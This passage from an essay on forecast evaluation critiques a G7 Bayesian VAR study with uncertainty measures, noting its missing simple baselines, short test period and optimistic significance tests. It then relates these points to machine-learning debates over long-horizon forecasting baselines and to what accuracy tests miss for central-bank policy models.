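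These points matter for *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks* (Sengupta, Singh and Chakraborty, October 2025), which reports that a Bayesian VAR with measures of uncertainty outperforms 14 benchmarks 12 and 24 months ahead. The study covers unemployment, the real exchange rate, the short-term interest rate, the oil price and inflation for each G7 country. The uncertainty measures come from newspaper coverage of economic policy, geopolitical risk, US stock market volatility and US monetary policy. The monthly data run from January 1995 to March 2024.

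The benchmarks include an ordinary VAR, a VAR that switches between regimes, exponential smoothing and 11 machine learning models, but not a no-change forecast, a historical mean or a univariate autoregression. One accuracy measure divides each model's error by that of a seasonal no-change forecast, but that forecast's error comes from the estimation sample, so the measure does not show which would have been more accurate in the test period.

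Among these 15 models, the Bayesian VAR was the most consistent. It had the best average rank for each of the five variables, though it tied for the oil price. It had the lowest RMSE for 10 of the 35 country-variable combinations at 12 months. At 24 months it had the lowest for 12, more than any other model. Four of those 12 wins were for the oil price, which is the same series in every country. It won none for interest rates.

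The test period seems very short. Sengupta and colleagues describe a rolling design, but their formulas average the errors over the 12 or 24 months after the estimation sample ends. If so, each RMSE comes from a single forecast path, and the 24-month path covers roughly April 2022 to March 2024. US unemployment stayed between about 3 and 4.2 per cent in those months. A no-change forecast from March 2022 would have been less than one point off throughout, while the Bayesian VAR's RMSE was 1.31 points. The ordinary VAR also did much better than the Bayesian one in this test.

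The uncertainty measures may have contributed little. One setting controls how far their coefficients can move from zero, and according to the study, higher values let uncertainty have a stronger effect. The search for the best settings chose zero in 11 of 14 cases, so uncertainty apparently had almost no effect in those models. Another setting, active in most of the models, pulls the VAR toward a random walk. Much of the gain over the other models may therefore come from this built-in no-change forecast, the benchmark the study leaves out.

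One significance test ranks all 15 models by RMSE and places several neural networks significantly below the Bayesian VAR. The pairwise tests cover only two rivals, the ordinary VAR and one machine learning method. At 24 months, 13 of 14 Diebold-Mariano tests rejected equal accuracy at the 10 per cent level. These tests allow for correlation only between errors in neighbouring months, but errors along a 24-month path usually persist for much longer, so the p-values are probably too low. The data come from the FRED database, and the study does not describe using vintages. This is a smaller problem, because agencies revise unemployment and consumer prices relatively little. The study supports shrinkage over unrestricted VARs and large neural networks in small samples, but it leaves open whether the model beats simple forecasts, or would have done so before 2022.

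### The same dispute in machine learning

Machine learning researchers also debate whether complex models beat simple ones at long-horizon forecasting. In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) object that new neural networks are tested on nine standard datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather, that mostly have strong daily or weekly cycles. Simple methods capture such cycles well, but many papers leave these methods out of the comparison. Saqur and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which one-layer linear models beat the leading transformers on all nine datasets. Their draft leaves its discussion of counterarguments for later. In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) trained about 5,000 networks to compare eight models on 14 datasets and found that small changes in the set-up altered the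 ranking. Saqur and colleagues want simple baselines to be compulsory, and Brigato and colleagues want statistical tests. The evidence on cycles transfers poorly to macroeconomics, because agencies usually remove seasonal patterns before publishing data, but the advice about baselines applies equally.

### What accuracy tests do not measure

A central bank also needs to know what would happen if it raised interest rates by a point, or why inflation rose last year. Simple rules cannot answer these questions, which is one reason to keep a structural model even when its central forecasts are no better.

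Accuracy tests can easily miss an effect that matters for policy. Suppose policy moves inflation by about 0.3 percentage points in a typical year, and unforeseeable events move it by 1 point. A model that includes the exact policy effect would have an RMSE only 4 per cent lower than a model that omits it, and a Diebold-Mariano test would need about 180 separate forecasts for an even chance of detecting the difference. Conversely, the gap between long and short interest rates has helped to predict recessions, but that does not show what would happen if a central bank deliberately changed the gap.

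There is some truth to the objection that people could use this argument to excuse any weak model, since nobody observes the economy under policies the central bank did not choose. A model that forecasts badly because it has the wrong long-run mean or the wrong slope for the Phillips curve will probably give misleading scenarios too, so its defenders should at least show where the errors come from.

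Economists can also test the model after the event by putting in the actual path of interest rates or energy prices and checking whether its conditional forecast beats a simple rule given the same information. Meese and Rogoff did this for exchange rates, and Peneva and colleagues did something similar for inflation after 2020. Economists can also compare the model's predicted effect of a rate rise with estimates from past surprise changes in policy. If the model also does badly on these tests, there is little reason to trust its scenarios, however detailed its account of the economy.
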